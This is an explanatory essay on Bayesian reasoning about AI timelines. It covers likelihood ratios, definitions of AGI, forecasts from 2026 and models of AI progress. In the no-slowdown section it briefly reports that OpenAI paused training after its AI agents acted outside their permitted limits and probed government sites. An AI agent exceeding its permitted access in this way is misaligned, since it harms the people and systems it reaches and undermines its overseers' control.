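# Turning Short and Long AI Timelines into Hypotheses That Assign Probabilities to AI Releases

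## Why a date alone does not predict an AI release

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, and the forecast is usually a date, such as "AGI by 2030" or "not before 2040". When a company releases a new AI system, people with such forecasts argue over whether the release favours the early dates or the late ones. The standard way to work this out in probability theory is to compare how probable the release was if AGI comes early with how probable it was if AGI comes late.

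The short hypothesis is that AGI, however one defines it, arrives by the end of 2030. The middle hypothesis is that it arrives between 2031 and 2040, and the long hypothesis is that it arrives after 2040 or never.

Knowing that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030 is not enough to determine how likely OpenAI was to release the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. If the milestone arrives in 2029 because companies kept training larger models of the same kind and the models kept improving, then a system about as capable as GPT-4 in early 2023 is an expected step along the way. But if language models stall and a quite different method, invented in 2027, reaches the milestone in 2029, that success does not make GPT-4's release in 2023 especially likely. The long hypothesis also covers different paths. Language models might reach GPT-4's level early and stall soon afterwards, or progress might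 be slow throughout, in which case GPT-4 in 2023 would be a surprise.

An arrival date in 2029 and a release in 2023 both result from whatever drives AI progress. The later date cannot influence the earlier release, so it is evidence about the release only through what it implies about those causes. Many different causes could lead to the same date, so the date alone does not determine the release's probability. That probability can come from a progress model, which is an account of what drives AI progress that is specific enough to assign probabilities to both arrival dates and releases.

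A blood test counts for or against a disorder only in light of further claims about how the disorder affects the test's result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. Philosophers call these claims auxiliary hypotheses. For AI timelines, the progress model plays this role. Doctors can check their auxiliary hypotheses against thousands of patients, but we have no past cases of AGI arriving by 2030 to check a progress model against, so it has to come from argument.

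### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule that turns such probabilities into a change of opinion is Bayes' rule, and its simplest version works with odds. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, illustrates it with a patient from a population that has one sick person for every four healthy ones. The odds that the patient is sick, before any test, are therefore 1 to 4; these are the prior odds. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and also for 30% of healthy people. Each percentage is a likelihood, meaning the probability that a hypothesis gives to an observation. Dividing 90% by 30% gives the likelihood ratio, which is 3. Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

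posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

So a positive test raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting patients gives the same result. Of 100 such patients, 20 are sick and 18 of them test positive, while 24 of the 80 healthy patients also test positive. That makes 42 positive tests, of which 18, or about 43%, come from sick patients.

For a release E, with S for the short hypothesis and L for the long one, and with the upright bar read as "given", the same rule is:

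P(S|E) / P(L|E) = P(S) / P(L) × P(E|S) / P(E|L)

In everyday speech, people easily confuse the probability of a positive test given sickness, which is 90% in the patient's case, with the probability of sickness given a positive test, which is 43%. Similarly, P(E|S), the probability of the release if the milestone arrives by 2030, differs from P(S|E), the probability that the milestone arrives by 2030 given that the release has happened. Someone can consistently think that a release was almost certain on the short hypothesis and that the short hypothesis is improbable, because the prior odds were low or because the release was almost certain on the long hypothesis too.

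Arguments about AI often consider only how well a release fits one hypothesis. Suppose the odds that a patient is sick are 1 to 4, and a test comes back positive for 90% of sick people. If it also comes back positive for 90% of healthy people, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a positive result leaves the odds at 1 to 4. Similarly, we can't tell whether a release that fits short timelines well should change the odds until we work out how well it fits long ones. In Bayes' rule, an observation affects the odds only through the likelihood ratio, so if two hypotheses gave the same probability to every possible release, no release could be evidence for one over the other.

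Odds also let us compare two hypotheses without considering the others. In Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a detective gives Reverend Green an 80% chance of being the murderer, Miss White 8%, Colonel Mustard 4%, and everyone else a combined 8%. The detective then learns that the victim was killed with a wrench, which Green would have used with probability 60%, White with 90% and Mustard with 30%. Before this, the odds of Green to White were 10 to 1. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 60 to 90 gives about 6.7 to 1, whatever the detective believes about everyone else. We can compare the short hypothesis with the long one in the same way, leaving out the middle one.

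### Simple and composite hypotheses

The sick patient was an easy case because each hypothesis came with a percentage, which many hypotheses lack. If a coin lands heads three times in a row, the hypothesis "This coin lands heads 60% of the time" gives that result a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Statisticians call this hypothesis simple because it gives a definite probability to any run of tosses. The hypothesis that the coin is fair is also simple and gives three heads a probability of 0.125, so the likelihood ratio between the two is about 1.7.

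"This coin is biased toward heads" is a composite hypothesis, one made of several models that give different probabilities to the same observation. Three heads in a row has a probability of about 0.13 if the coin lands heads 51% of the time, and 0.97 if it lands heads 99% of the time. The hypothesis gives a single probability only after someone lists the possible biases and assigns each a weight, which is its probability assuming the coin is biased toward heads. For example, if the bias is either 60% or 90%, with equal weight, three heads has a probability of 0.216 in the first case and 0.729 in the second. The average, 0.4725, is the likelihood of the composite hypothesis, about 3.8 times that of the fair coin.

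The general formula, for a hypothesis H made up of models M, is:

P(E|H) = sum over models of P(M|H) × P(E|M,H)

Each term multiplies a model's weight by the probability that the model gives to the observation, and their sum is the averaged likelihood. Kass and Raftery (1995) call it the marginal likelihood or integrated likelihood in *Bayes Factors*, a standard review of the method. The ratio of two averaged likelihoods is the Bayes factor, which replaces the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. The two ratios are equal when both hypotheses are simple. Etz (2015), writing for psychologists, describes the Bayes factor as a weighted average likelihood ratio and recommends it because theories in psychology are seldom precise enough to predict a single value. Theories about when AGI will arrive are not much more precise.

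The weights in the formula are conditional on the hypothesis. Under the short hypothesis, each weight is the probability that a particular progress model explains the milestone's arrival, given that it arrives by 2030, and the weights add up to one. The same model can therefore have a large weight under one hypothesis and a small weight under the other. Philosophers disagree over whether a likelihood that depends on such weights can be objective.

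Kass and Raftery stress averaging over the models rather than picking the best one. The averaged likelihood is the probability someone could have assigned to the data before seeing any, when nobody knew which model would fit best. *Think Bayes*, a textbook from Green Tea Press, has an example that shows the problem with picking the best model. A Belgian one-euro coin, spun on its edge 250 times, came up heads 140 times. If "biased" means "lands heads with probability 140/250", the data are 6.1 times as probable as they are for a fair coin. But a definition copied from the result would make almost any result count as evidence of bias. If "biased" means that the probability of heads is either 40% or 60%, each with a weight of one half, this ratio, the Bayes factor, drops to 1.3. The 60% coin alone would score about 2.7, but the 40% coin practically never produces 140 heads, so averaging the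 two halves the score. If "biased" means that every percentage from 0 to 100 other than 50 is equally probable, the factor is 0.47 and the data slightly favour the fair coin.

"AGI by 2030" is much more like "biased" than "60% heads", because it includes many models that can give the same release different probabilities. Judging the whole hypothesis by whichever model turns out to have predicted a release best repeats the mistake of defining the bias as 140/250. The short hypothesis's prediction has to account for all of its models, including those in which the release was unlikely, and the same is true of the long hypothesis.

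### Reasoning from inside a hypothesis

The formula is easy to apply once the entries exist, but getting them is harder. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, is about that difficulty. It began as a reply to people who complained that others had "failed to update" on recent progress in AI. Its first requirement is the ability to "mentally inhabit a world where each hypothesis is just true", including hypotheses one thinks very unlikely. This means knowing each hypothesis in enough detail to imagine an observation and deduce what else would follow if the hypothesis were true.

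Textbook examples make this requirement easy to miss because they meet it so easily. A world in which a particular patient is sick looks almost exactly like the actual one, and everybody can picture a bent coin. A world in which somebody else's theory of AI development is true takes much more work to imagine. The essay says this is probably harder than passing an Ideological Turing Test, in which a person must state an opponent's view so well that its supporters take the speaker for one of their own. It also says that even the people who first proposed the rival theories often cannot imagine such worlds.

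Sceptics and believers in early AGI both have to estimate the probability of a release by supposing that the timeline they doubt is correct. A sceptic estimating P(E|S) has to suppose that the milestone arrives in, say, 2029, and ask what must have happened in the years before. The sceptic should not lower the estimate because the supposition seems far-fetched. The prior odds already include that doubt, so including it in the likelihood would count it twice. A believer in early AGI may instead imagine the long hypothesis as a world where progress stops tomorrow, so that every new release refutes it. Many people who expect AGI after 2040 would be comfortable with several more years of impressive releases, and a fair P(E|L) has to be based on the world they expect.

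A catch-all such as "something else" cannot stand in for a hypothesis, because it is only what remains after one has listed the explanations one can think of, and it contains no details to reason from. The LessWrong essay uses a murder as an example. A detective who has no idea how anybody could have done it cannot say how probable the clues are if the butler did it, which is why such stories center on finding the weapon or the time of death. The essay allows that a single concrete hypothesis can sometimes be compared with "I don't know", but asks for at least one, and ideally two, that explain most of the evidence.

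The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point formally. The probability of the evidence given that none of the listed hypotheses is true can almost never be determined, because calculating it would require averaging over models that nobody has described, using weights that nobody has set. Arbital's detective example shows the problem this causes. Once the wrench is taken into account, Green's probability is 85% if the unnamed suspects would never use a wrench and 75% if they always would. Nothing in the story decides between these, although Green's odds against White are the same in both. The detective can still say that Green's probability is at most 85%, the figure for a list with no one else on it.

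The comparison is less reliable when the catch-all is part of one of the two hypotheses being compared. Suppose a tenth of the weight under the short hypothesis goes to "some model nobody has thought of". Its likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1, so it adds between 0 and 0.1 to the average. That hardly matters if the named models already contribute 0.6. But if they contribute 0.02, the averaged likelihood could be as high as 0.12, six times as large, and the Bayes factor is uncertain by the same multiple. This uncertainty is greatest for surprising releases, which people most want to interpret.

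The long hypothesis is especially prone to becoming a catch-all without anyone noticing. "After 2040 or never" is easily read as "the short hypothesis is wrong for some reason", which doesn't specify a probability for GPT-4 or anything else. The long hypothesis needs its own models that each specify what holds AI back and when the effects would begin to show.

The forecaster first fixes the milestone, the dates and the exact description of the release. They then list the progress models that could make the short hypothesis true and those that could make the long one true, and weight each model assuming its hypothesis holds. Next, they work out the probability of the release under every model, take the weighted average within each hypothesis, and divide the short average by the long one. They try other weights to see how much the ratio changes, and update the weights using this release before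 judging the next.

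## Fixing the milestone, the dates and the conditions

"AGI by 2030" leaves open what counts as AGI, what has to have happened by 2030, and what the forecaster assumes governments and companies will do in the meantime. A forecaster has to settle these questions before choosing progress models, because the same model can belong to the short hypothesis under one definition of AGI and to the long hypothesis under another.

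### Definitions in use

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely drops the term AGI, using it only as a loose name for a set of milestones, each with its own definition. An Automated Coder can "fully automate an AGI project's coding work, replacing the project's entire coding staff". In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described this milestone more plainly as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher can "fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete". Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks".

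The group also made these descriptions closer to a test. A TED-AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must also be able to do any tenth of those jobs using half of the country's AI computing power, so an AI that needs too much computing power to run at scale would not count.

The other common definitions also concern non-physical work, but their requirements differ. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue that Habryka organized in 2023, three forecasters discussed when AI would be "able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prepare for "Exceptional AGI" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define it as an AI that performs at the level of the "99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks".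 "A wide range" is a weaker requirement than "virtually all", so an AI that matched the best programmers, lawyers and mathematicians but could not manage a project might be an Exceptional AGI without being a TED-AI.

The most demanding definition comes from a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost at most five times as much as the human labour. Because of the word "every", the date depends on the last occupation in which AI meets this standard. If AI overtook professionals in everything except psychotherapy,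 the milestone would not have been reached, although the same AI might already do 99% of remote jobs. A footnote words the definition differently, as beating "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That version allows some exceptions but sets a higher standard on each task.

Two other widely cited definitions come from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Its *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised, tested* concerns a single software system that can pass several tests, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human". One is a Turing test, in which the AI has to pass for a human in conversation. People usually call this milestone "weakly general AI". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction market that copies Metaculus' harder question, requires a two-hour Turing test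 in which the judges try to expose the machine. According to a copy of the question on Longterm Wiki, the system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AGI forecasts, raises two objections to the website's definition. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI that could do remote jobs or help with scientific research might still fail. It also doesn't require working independently over long periods or having new scientific insights, so an AI could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

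A definition that compares AI with people must also specify which people. The Forecasting Research Institute uses professionals' performance in 2025. Without a fixed year, the standard would rise as AI helped professionals get better at their jobs, and the milestone could move further away even as AI improved.

### One view of progress, two hypotheses

A forecaster might expect AI companies to automate their own research in 2029, because AI experiments give quick and measurable results. The same forecaster might expect occupations whose results take years to judge, such as senior management, not to be automated until 2043. This view belongs to the short hypothesis if the milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, and to the long one if the milestone is AGI as the expert survey defines it.

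The forecaster's beliefs about AI, including how likely OpenAI was to release GPT-4 in March 2023, have not changed. So if those beliefs predicted GPT-4 well, that success would count in favour of short timelines under one definition and long timelines under the other. Two people who agreed about everything in AI's past and future could report opposite results if they used different definitions.

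Published forecasts show the same effect. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blog's author defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates separately how long it will take from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives even odds to less than ten years. Adding ten years to 2034 gives 2044, so changing "can do" to "does" moves the central date from the middle hypothesis to the long one. (Medians don't add exactly, and his single likeliest scenario is faster, with AI doing more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.)

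The choice of milestone has little effect on a forecaster's date if they expect the milestones to arrive months apart, but a large effect if they expect decades between them. Forecasters disagree about this gap too. The blogger thezvi expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to TED-AI, because a company could use it to build better AI. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, would follow an Automated Coder within three years.

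### The forecasts of late 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In April and May of that year, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AGI in 2050. Other forecasts fall within this 23-year gap.

| Milestone | Source of the forecast | Central date | Hypothesis |
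|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | short |
| General AI, including robotics | Metaculus forecasters, in a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki | 2032 | middle |
| AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs | Astral Codex Ten | 2034 | middle |
| AI better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | 2050 | long |

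Harder definitions probably explain only part of the difference between the dates in the table. TED-AI is the milestone closest to the one in the expert survey, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Restating the November forecast in terms of TED-AI therefore delays their date by perhaps a year. The requirements about cost, sale and "every" occupation would delay it further, but probably not by two decades. In December 2025, when the group's timelines were longer, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its forecasters, gave only a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

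The experts' other answers also point to a disagreement about the speed of progress. The survey asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. Such an AI would still be far from able to replace a research department. Someone who thinks it might take until 2030 is therefore unlikely to expect an AI that can replace a research department in 2027, however one words the definition.

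Some of the gap may come from the timing of the survey. The median expert predicted that the best AI would reach 3.4 hours on this measure by the end of 2026. METR, which runs the tests, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts might well have given earlier dates in November, though we can't tell how much earlier.

The 2023 dialogue is the clearest evidence that forecasts also differ for reasons other than definitions, because all three participants answered the same question about remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Ege Erdil's was 40. These medians fall in 2027, 2036 and 2063, under the short, middle and long hypotheses respectively. The 36-year spread, none of which comes from the definition, is larger than the gap between the two forecasts of 2026.

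Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reach a similar conclusion for the field as a whole. They find that definitions explain some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. Wording can still have a large effect. They cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even when the definition stays the same, rephrasing a survey question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. A shift of that size would account for about half of the 23 years, so some of the apparent disagreement about AI in the 2026 figures could come from the phrasing of the questions.

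Newer figures have not closed the gap. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the evidence behind the short forecasts, arguing that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts assume, and that the difference is growing. This disagreement is about facts, so no definition would resolve it. Inc. Russia, however, reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Its report does not define AGI, so it is hard to know which row of the table his figure should be compared with.

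### Why the years from 2031 to 2040 need their own hypothesis

Many forecasters put a lot of probability on the 2030s. Drawing straight lines between the percentages in the author's forecast on Astral Codex Ten gives about 36% for arrival by the end of 2030, 28% for 2031 to 2040 and 36% for later or never. Comparing the short hypothesis with the long one ignores the 28%, and comparing "by 2030" with "not by 2030" can seem simpler.

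The hypothesis "not by 2030" includes worlds in which the milestone arrives in 2032, and in 2023 those worlds would have looked much like worlds in which it arrives in 2029. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a release has a probability of 0.8 under the short hypothesis, 0.7 under the middle one and 0.2 under the long one. The likelihood ratio of short to long is 4. If the middle and long hypotheses are equally probable, the release has a probability of 0.45 under "not by 2030", and the ratio of short to "not by 2030" is about 1.8. If the middle hypothesis is three times as probable as the long one, that ratio is about 1.4.

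Two people who agree on how well each hypothesis predicts a release can still get different ratios for "by 2030" against "not by 2030", because they spread their probability differently over the later years. The ratio for short against long does not depend on that spread. Someone who says a release is strong evidence for short timelines should say which hypothesis they are comparing short timelines with. In the made-up case, the release is good evidence against the long hypothesis but hardly any evidence against the middle one.

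To get a probability for the short hypothesis, rather than its odds against the long one, we need to include the middle hypothesis. A forecaster who starts with 36% on short, 28% on middle and 36% on long, and sees the release in the made-up case, multiplies each prior by its likelihood to get 0.288, 0.196 and 0.072. Dividing by their sum gives 52%, 35% and 13%. The odds of short against long have risen from 1:1 to 4:1, but the probability of the short hypothesis has risen only from 36% to 52%, because the middle hypothesis also gained.

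The ten-year gap between the two hypotheses also limits the effect of small delays. If the long hypothesis began in January 2031, a delay of a few weeks would move a progress model with an arrival date in December 2030 from the short hypothesis to the long one. With the gap, a delay that small can only move a model into or out of the middle hypothesis.

### What "never" adds

The expert survey's median of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the date with even odds to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two different questions. The long hypothesis then has close to 80% of the probability. Leaving out the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never would make the experts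 look noticeably more confident in an earlier date than they are.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* has a scale that ends in 2199, and in a 2025 copy of the page forecasters put a 2.3% probability beyond 2199. If a forecaster includes "never" in the long hypothesis, the three hypotheses cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to one.

Including "never" also makes the long hypothesis more varied. AGI might never arrive because language models stop improving and nobody finds another method, because governments permanently ban it, or because a catastrophe ends the research. Bans and catastrophes therefore need their own models alongside the technical ones.

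### The no-slowdown condition

Lifland and colleagues make their forecast for 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such a slowdown is a real possibility. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In September it paused the training of its latest models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). According to thezvi's *AI #197*, by early December Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had published proposals for AI legislation in his second essay on pacing the field, and OpenAI had suggested a measure of progress that could help with pacing.

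A pause delays the milestone without making it harder to reach. Suppose companies could build AGI by 2029, but governments stop them in 2028 and lift the ban in 2045. A model that predicts this belongs to the long hypothesis because AGI arrives late, yet up to 2028 it predicts the same releases as the models in the short hypothesis. The more weight it has within the long hypothesis, the closer the likelihood ratio for any release before the ban comes to one. If the argument is about how difficult AGI is, such models only make releases less useful as evidence, and a forecaster can exclude them by assuming no deliberate slowdown.

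The assumption has to apply to both hypotheses. People often state the short hypothesis with the assumption and the long hypothesis without it, as in "AGI by 2030 unless we stop" against "AGI after 2040". The long hypothesis then includes worlds in which AGI was easy but people held it back, which the short hypothesis excludes.

The condition also changes what the result means. Someone who wants the probability that AGI will actually arrive by 2030 has to put the slowdown back in:

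P(S) = P(no slowdown) × P(S | no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(S | slowdown)

For example, if the short hypothesis has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. These numbers are invented, but people who quote forecasts from late 2026 often drop the condition, which is like treating the 60% as the overall chance.

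Assuming no slowdown also gives some evidence about difficulty. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents acted outside their permitted limits, and more capable agents can do more damage that way, so slowdowns are more likely in worlds where progress is fast. Suppose a hypothesis gives equal weight to a fast model and a slow model, and the probability of a pause is 50% under the fast model and 10% under the slow one. Assuming no pause then reduces the fast model's weight from 50% to about 36%. The forecaster therefore has to set the weights after adopting the condition.

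"Substantial" and "deliberate" both need a definition. A two-week slowdown is probably not substantial, and a two-year one clearly is. Shortages of chips, electricity or investment could also slow progress, and the AI Futures Project lists such limits among the factors its model has to account for. These limits are part of how hard AGI is to build, so they belong in the progress models rather than in the condition.

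### A checklist for stating the pair

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is an example of how to do this for someone else's claim. Its author gives Anthropic's prediction a definition precise enough for events to prove it right or wrong, and then works out what the years before the deadline would have to look like for it to come true. For a pair of timeline hypotheses, a forecaster should write down:

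- what the AI must be able to do, including the share of jobs or tasks and the human standard it has to meet, with a year for that standard;
- any limits on cost, computing power and preparation time;
- whether the date is when the system exists inside a company, when the company announces or sells it, or when people widely use it, and who decides that this has happened;
- the last day of each period, and which hypothesis includes "never";
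- which slowdowns the forecast rules out, with the same rule for both hypotheses.

To meet these requirements, the short hypothesis might be that, by 31 December 2030, outside evaluators confirm that some company has an AI that can do 95% of the remote jobs that existed in the United States in 2025, after three months of preparation and at no more than five times the cost of human workers. The long hypothesis might be that no outside evaluators confirm this by 31 December 2040. Both are conditional on no government order or agreement between companies halting the training of the most capable models for more than six months in total before the milestone arrives or 2040 ends.

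## Choosing the models of progress inside each hypothesis

After fixing the milestone and the dates, the forecaster needs to list the ways AI progress might go. A useful model of progress identifies what sets the pace, since calling one model "fast" and another "slow" would only repeat the dates.

A forecaster might consider four models of progress. In the feedback model, AI speeds up AI research, so progress accelerates. In the steady-trend model, capability keeps growing at the exponential rate of recent years. In the compute-limited model, growth slows when companies can no longer keep multiplying their spending on chips. In the missing-ingredient model, today's methods can't reach the milestone however far companies develop them, so the date depends on when someone finds a new idea.

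Real progress will probably mix these models. But their weights must add up to one, so the forecaster assigns each possible future to exactly one model, based on what mostly decides the date. If AI speeds up research but a chip shortage cancels the gain, capability grows at its old rate, so that future counts as a steady trend. The forecaster needs no model for bans or long pauses because the no-slowdown condition already excludes them.

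### Feedback from AI to AI research

Companies that build AI also use it to write code and run experiments. If better AI speeds up research, the research produces better AI sooner, which speeds up research again. The AI Futures Project's computer model is the most detailed version of this idea, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains it in three stages.

The first stage runs until AI can do all of a company's coding. The forecasters start from METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They extend the trend and guess how long a horizon AI would need to replace the coders. Then they adjust the trend for three effects. Companies may not be able to keep adding chips, staff and money at the present rate, which would slow growth, while AI's help with research speeds it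 up. The forecasters also expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially even without that help, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at regular intervals would never reach.

In the second stage, coding no longer holds research back, but someone still has to decide which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The forecasters call this skill research taste, and the stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher at it. How long that takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when it takes over the coding, and on whether the company has enough computing power to run all the experiments its AI coders can write.

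In the third stage, AI improves itself without people. Each advance uses up an idea and makes the next one harder to find, but it also improves the AI's research taste, so the AI learns more from each experiment. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. With Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only source of gains. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulated runs. Extra chips and faster coding also add to the speed.

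The forecast dates depend heavily on the strength of the feedback. The April 2025 version of the model, with its median settings, put a slightly different coding milestone in January 2027, and the December version put it in December 2031. Weaker feedback before the milestone accounts for about two of those five years. The April version had in effect assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, which ignores that new ideas get harder to find. The forecasters say that such corrections changed their minds more than new data did, which suggests that much of the feedback model still rests on judgement.

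Kokotajlo already expected strong feedback in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. In the dialogue that Habryka organized that year, Kokotajlo guessed that his team could go about ten times faster with an AI as good as a remote engineer. He thought better algorithms had produced roughly half of past progress, so research could advance quickly even if the supply of chips did not. Ajeya Cotra replied that a tenfold speed-up is a lot, and that much of the work behind each new model was tedious engineering on many fronts. She expected to see such a speed-up eventually, after companies had reorganized their work around the first AI engineers.

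The evidence on how much AI currently speeds up work is mixed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites an Anthropic survey in which researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity, and a METR study which found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had come to rely most on estimates of this speed-up, and less on time horizons, to predict when the first stage would end.

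The feedback model would be wrong if companies handed most of their coding to AI but their research went no faster, because experiments were waiting for chips or good ideas were scarce. If it is right, the gaps between major releases and the doubling time should both shrink over the next year or two, and the speed-up that programmers get from AI should keep growing. Revenue is another sign, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo said that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would shorten his forecast, while growth of twofold or less would lengthen it.

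### A steady exponential trend

The simplest model extrapolates the growth in AI time horizons. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps faster towards the end. Kokotajlo put the recent doubling time at about four months. If the doubling continues, the date of a milestone depends on the horizon it requires, which nobody knows. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month, at an 80% success rate, would be enough to fully automate coding, or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years.

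METR's May 2026 reading at that success rate was 3.1 hours, so a working month of about 167 hours is a little under six doublings away. A hundred working years is about 200,000 hours, or sixteen doublings. Counting forward from May 2026 gives these dates:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | late 2029 | spring 2028 |
| 100 working years | late 2035 | late 2031 |

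A steady trend therefore fits the short hypothesis or the middle one, depending on the horizon and the doubling time. It can also fit the long one, because METR's tasks come from software, where AI is strong, while the milestone covers 95% of remote jobs. Kokotajlo's forecast is also sensitive to the doubling time. When he replaced the faster-than-exponential curve in his settings with a plain exponential, his date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034, and a doubling time of four months brought it back to 2030.

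The three forecasters of 2023 disagreed about whether to trust such lines. Cotra and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, thought Kokotajlo's dates left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would correct for it by multiplying the expected time. Kokotajlo answered that the law applies to forecasts that imagine a series of steps, because people forget the steps that go wrong. He argued that a measured trend, such as the falling price of solar power, already includes the delays and so doesn't need the correction.

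Kokotajlo's answer supports extrapolating the trend line while the trend lasts, but it doesn't address how long that will be. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. Counting from 2019, the time-horizon trend would continue into the early 2030s. That covers the short hypothesis but ends before the years that matter for the long one.

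Under a steady trend, the 3.1-hour horizon of May 2026 would reach about 33 hours by May 2028 if it doubles every seven months, and about 200 hours if it doubles every four. A lasting change in the doubling time would count against this model, with a shorter doubling time favouring feedback and a longer one favouring compute limits. Such a change would be hard to measure because longer tasks cost more to build and to time people on. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, when the difference between a steady trend and an accelerating one might be starting to show. METR (2026) has since warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

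### Growth limited by chips

Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Chips improve much more slowly, so most of the remaining growth has to come from companies buying more of them and running them for longer. Companies can keep doing this while AI is a small expense. In 2023 Cotra wrote that companies had trained AI on "chump change", and she expected single training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, spending more would mean building new data centers, chip factories and plants to make the equipment for those factories, and progress would slow.

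The slowdown could be sharp. At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows 625-fold in four years. If budgets then stopped growing and the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a made-up but not absurd figure, the next 625-fold increase would take about 18 years. Better algorithms could make up for part of the slowdown, but researchers find them by running experiments, which also need chips, and Erdil expected software progress to slow along with spending.

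Forecasters who think this way tend to expect the milestone either soon, while companies can still scale up cheaply, or much later. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI able to replace remote workers would arrive before cheap scaling ran out. Small changes in her estimate of the computing AGI would need moved a lot of her probability from one side of that point to the other. In the invented forecaster's scheme, futures in which AI reaches the milestone before the compute limit mostly belong to the feedback or steady-trend models. The compute-limited model covers the futures in which the limit comes first, so it gives only a small probability to arrival by 2030.

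Kokotajlo held a milder version in December 2025. He suspected that time horizons had grown unusually fast since 2024 because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning could not keep growing at the same pace once it took up most of their training compute, and he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. His group's forecasts moved earlier over the following year, so the group does not seem to have seen clear signs of a slowdown in 2026.

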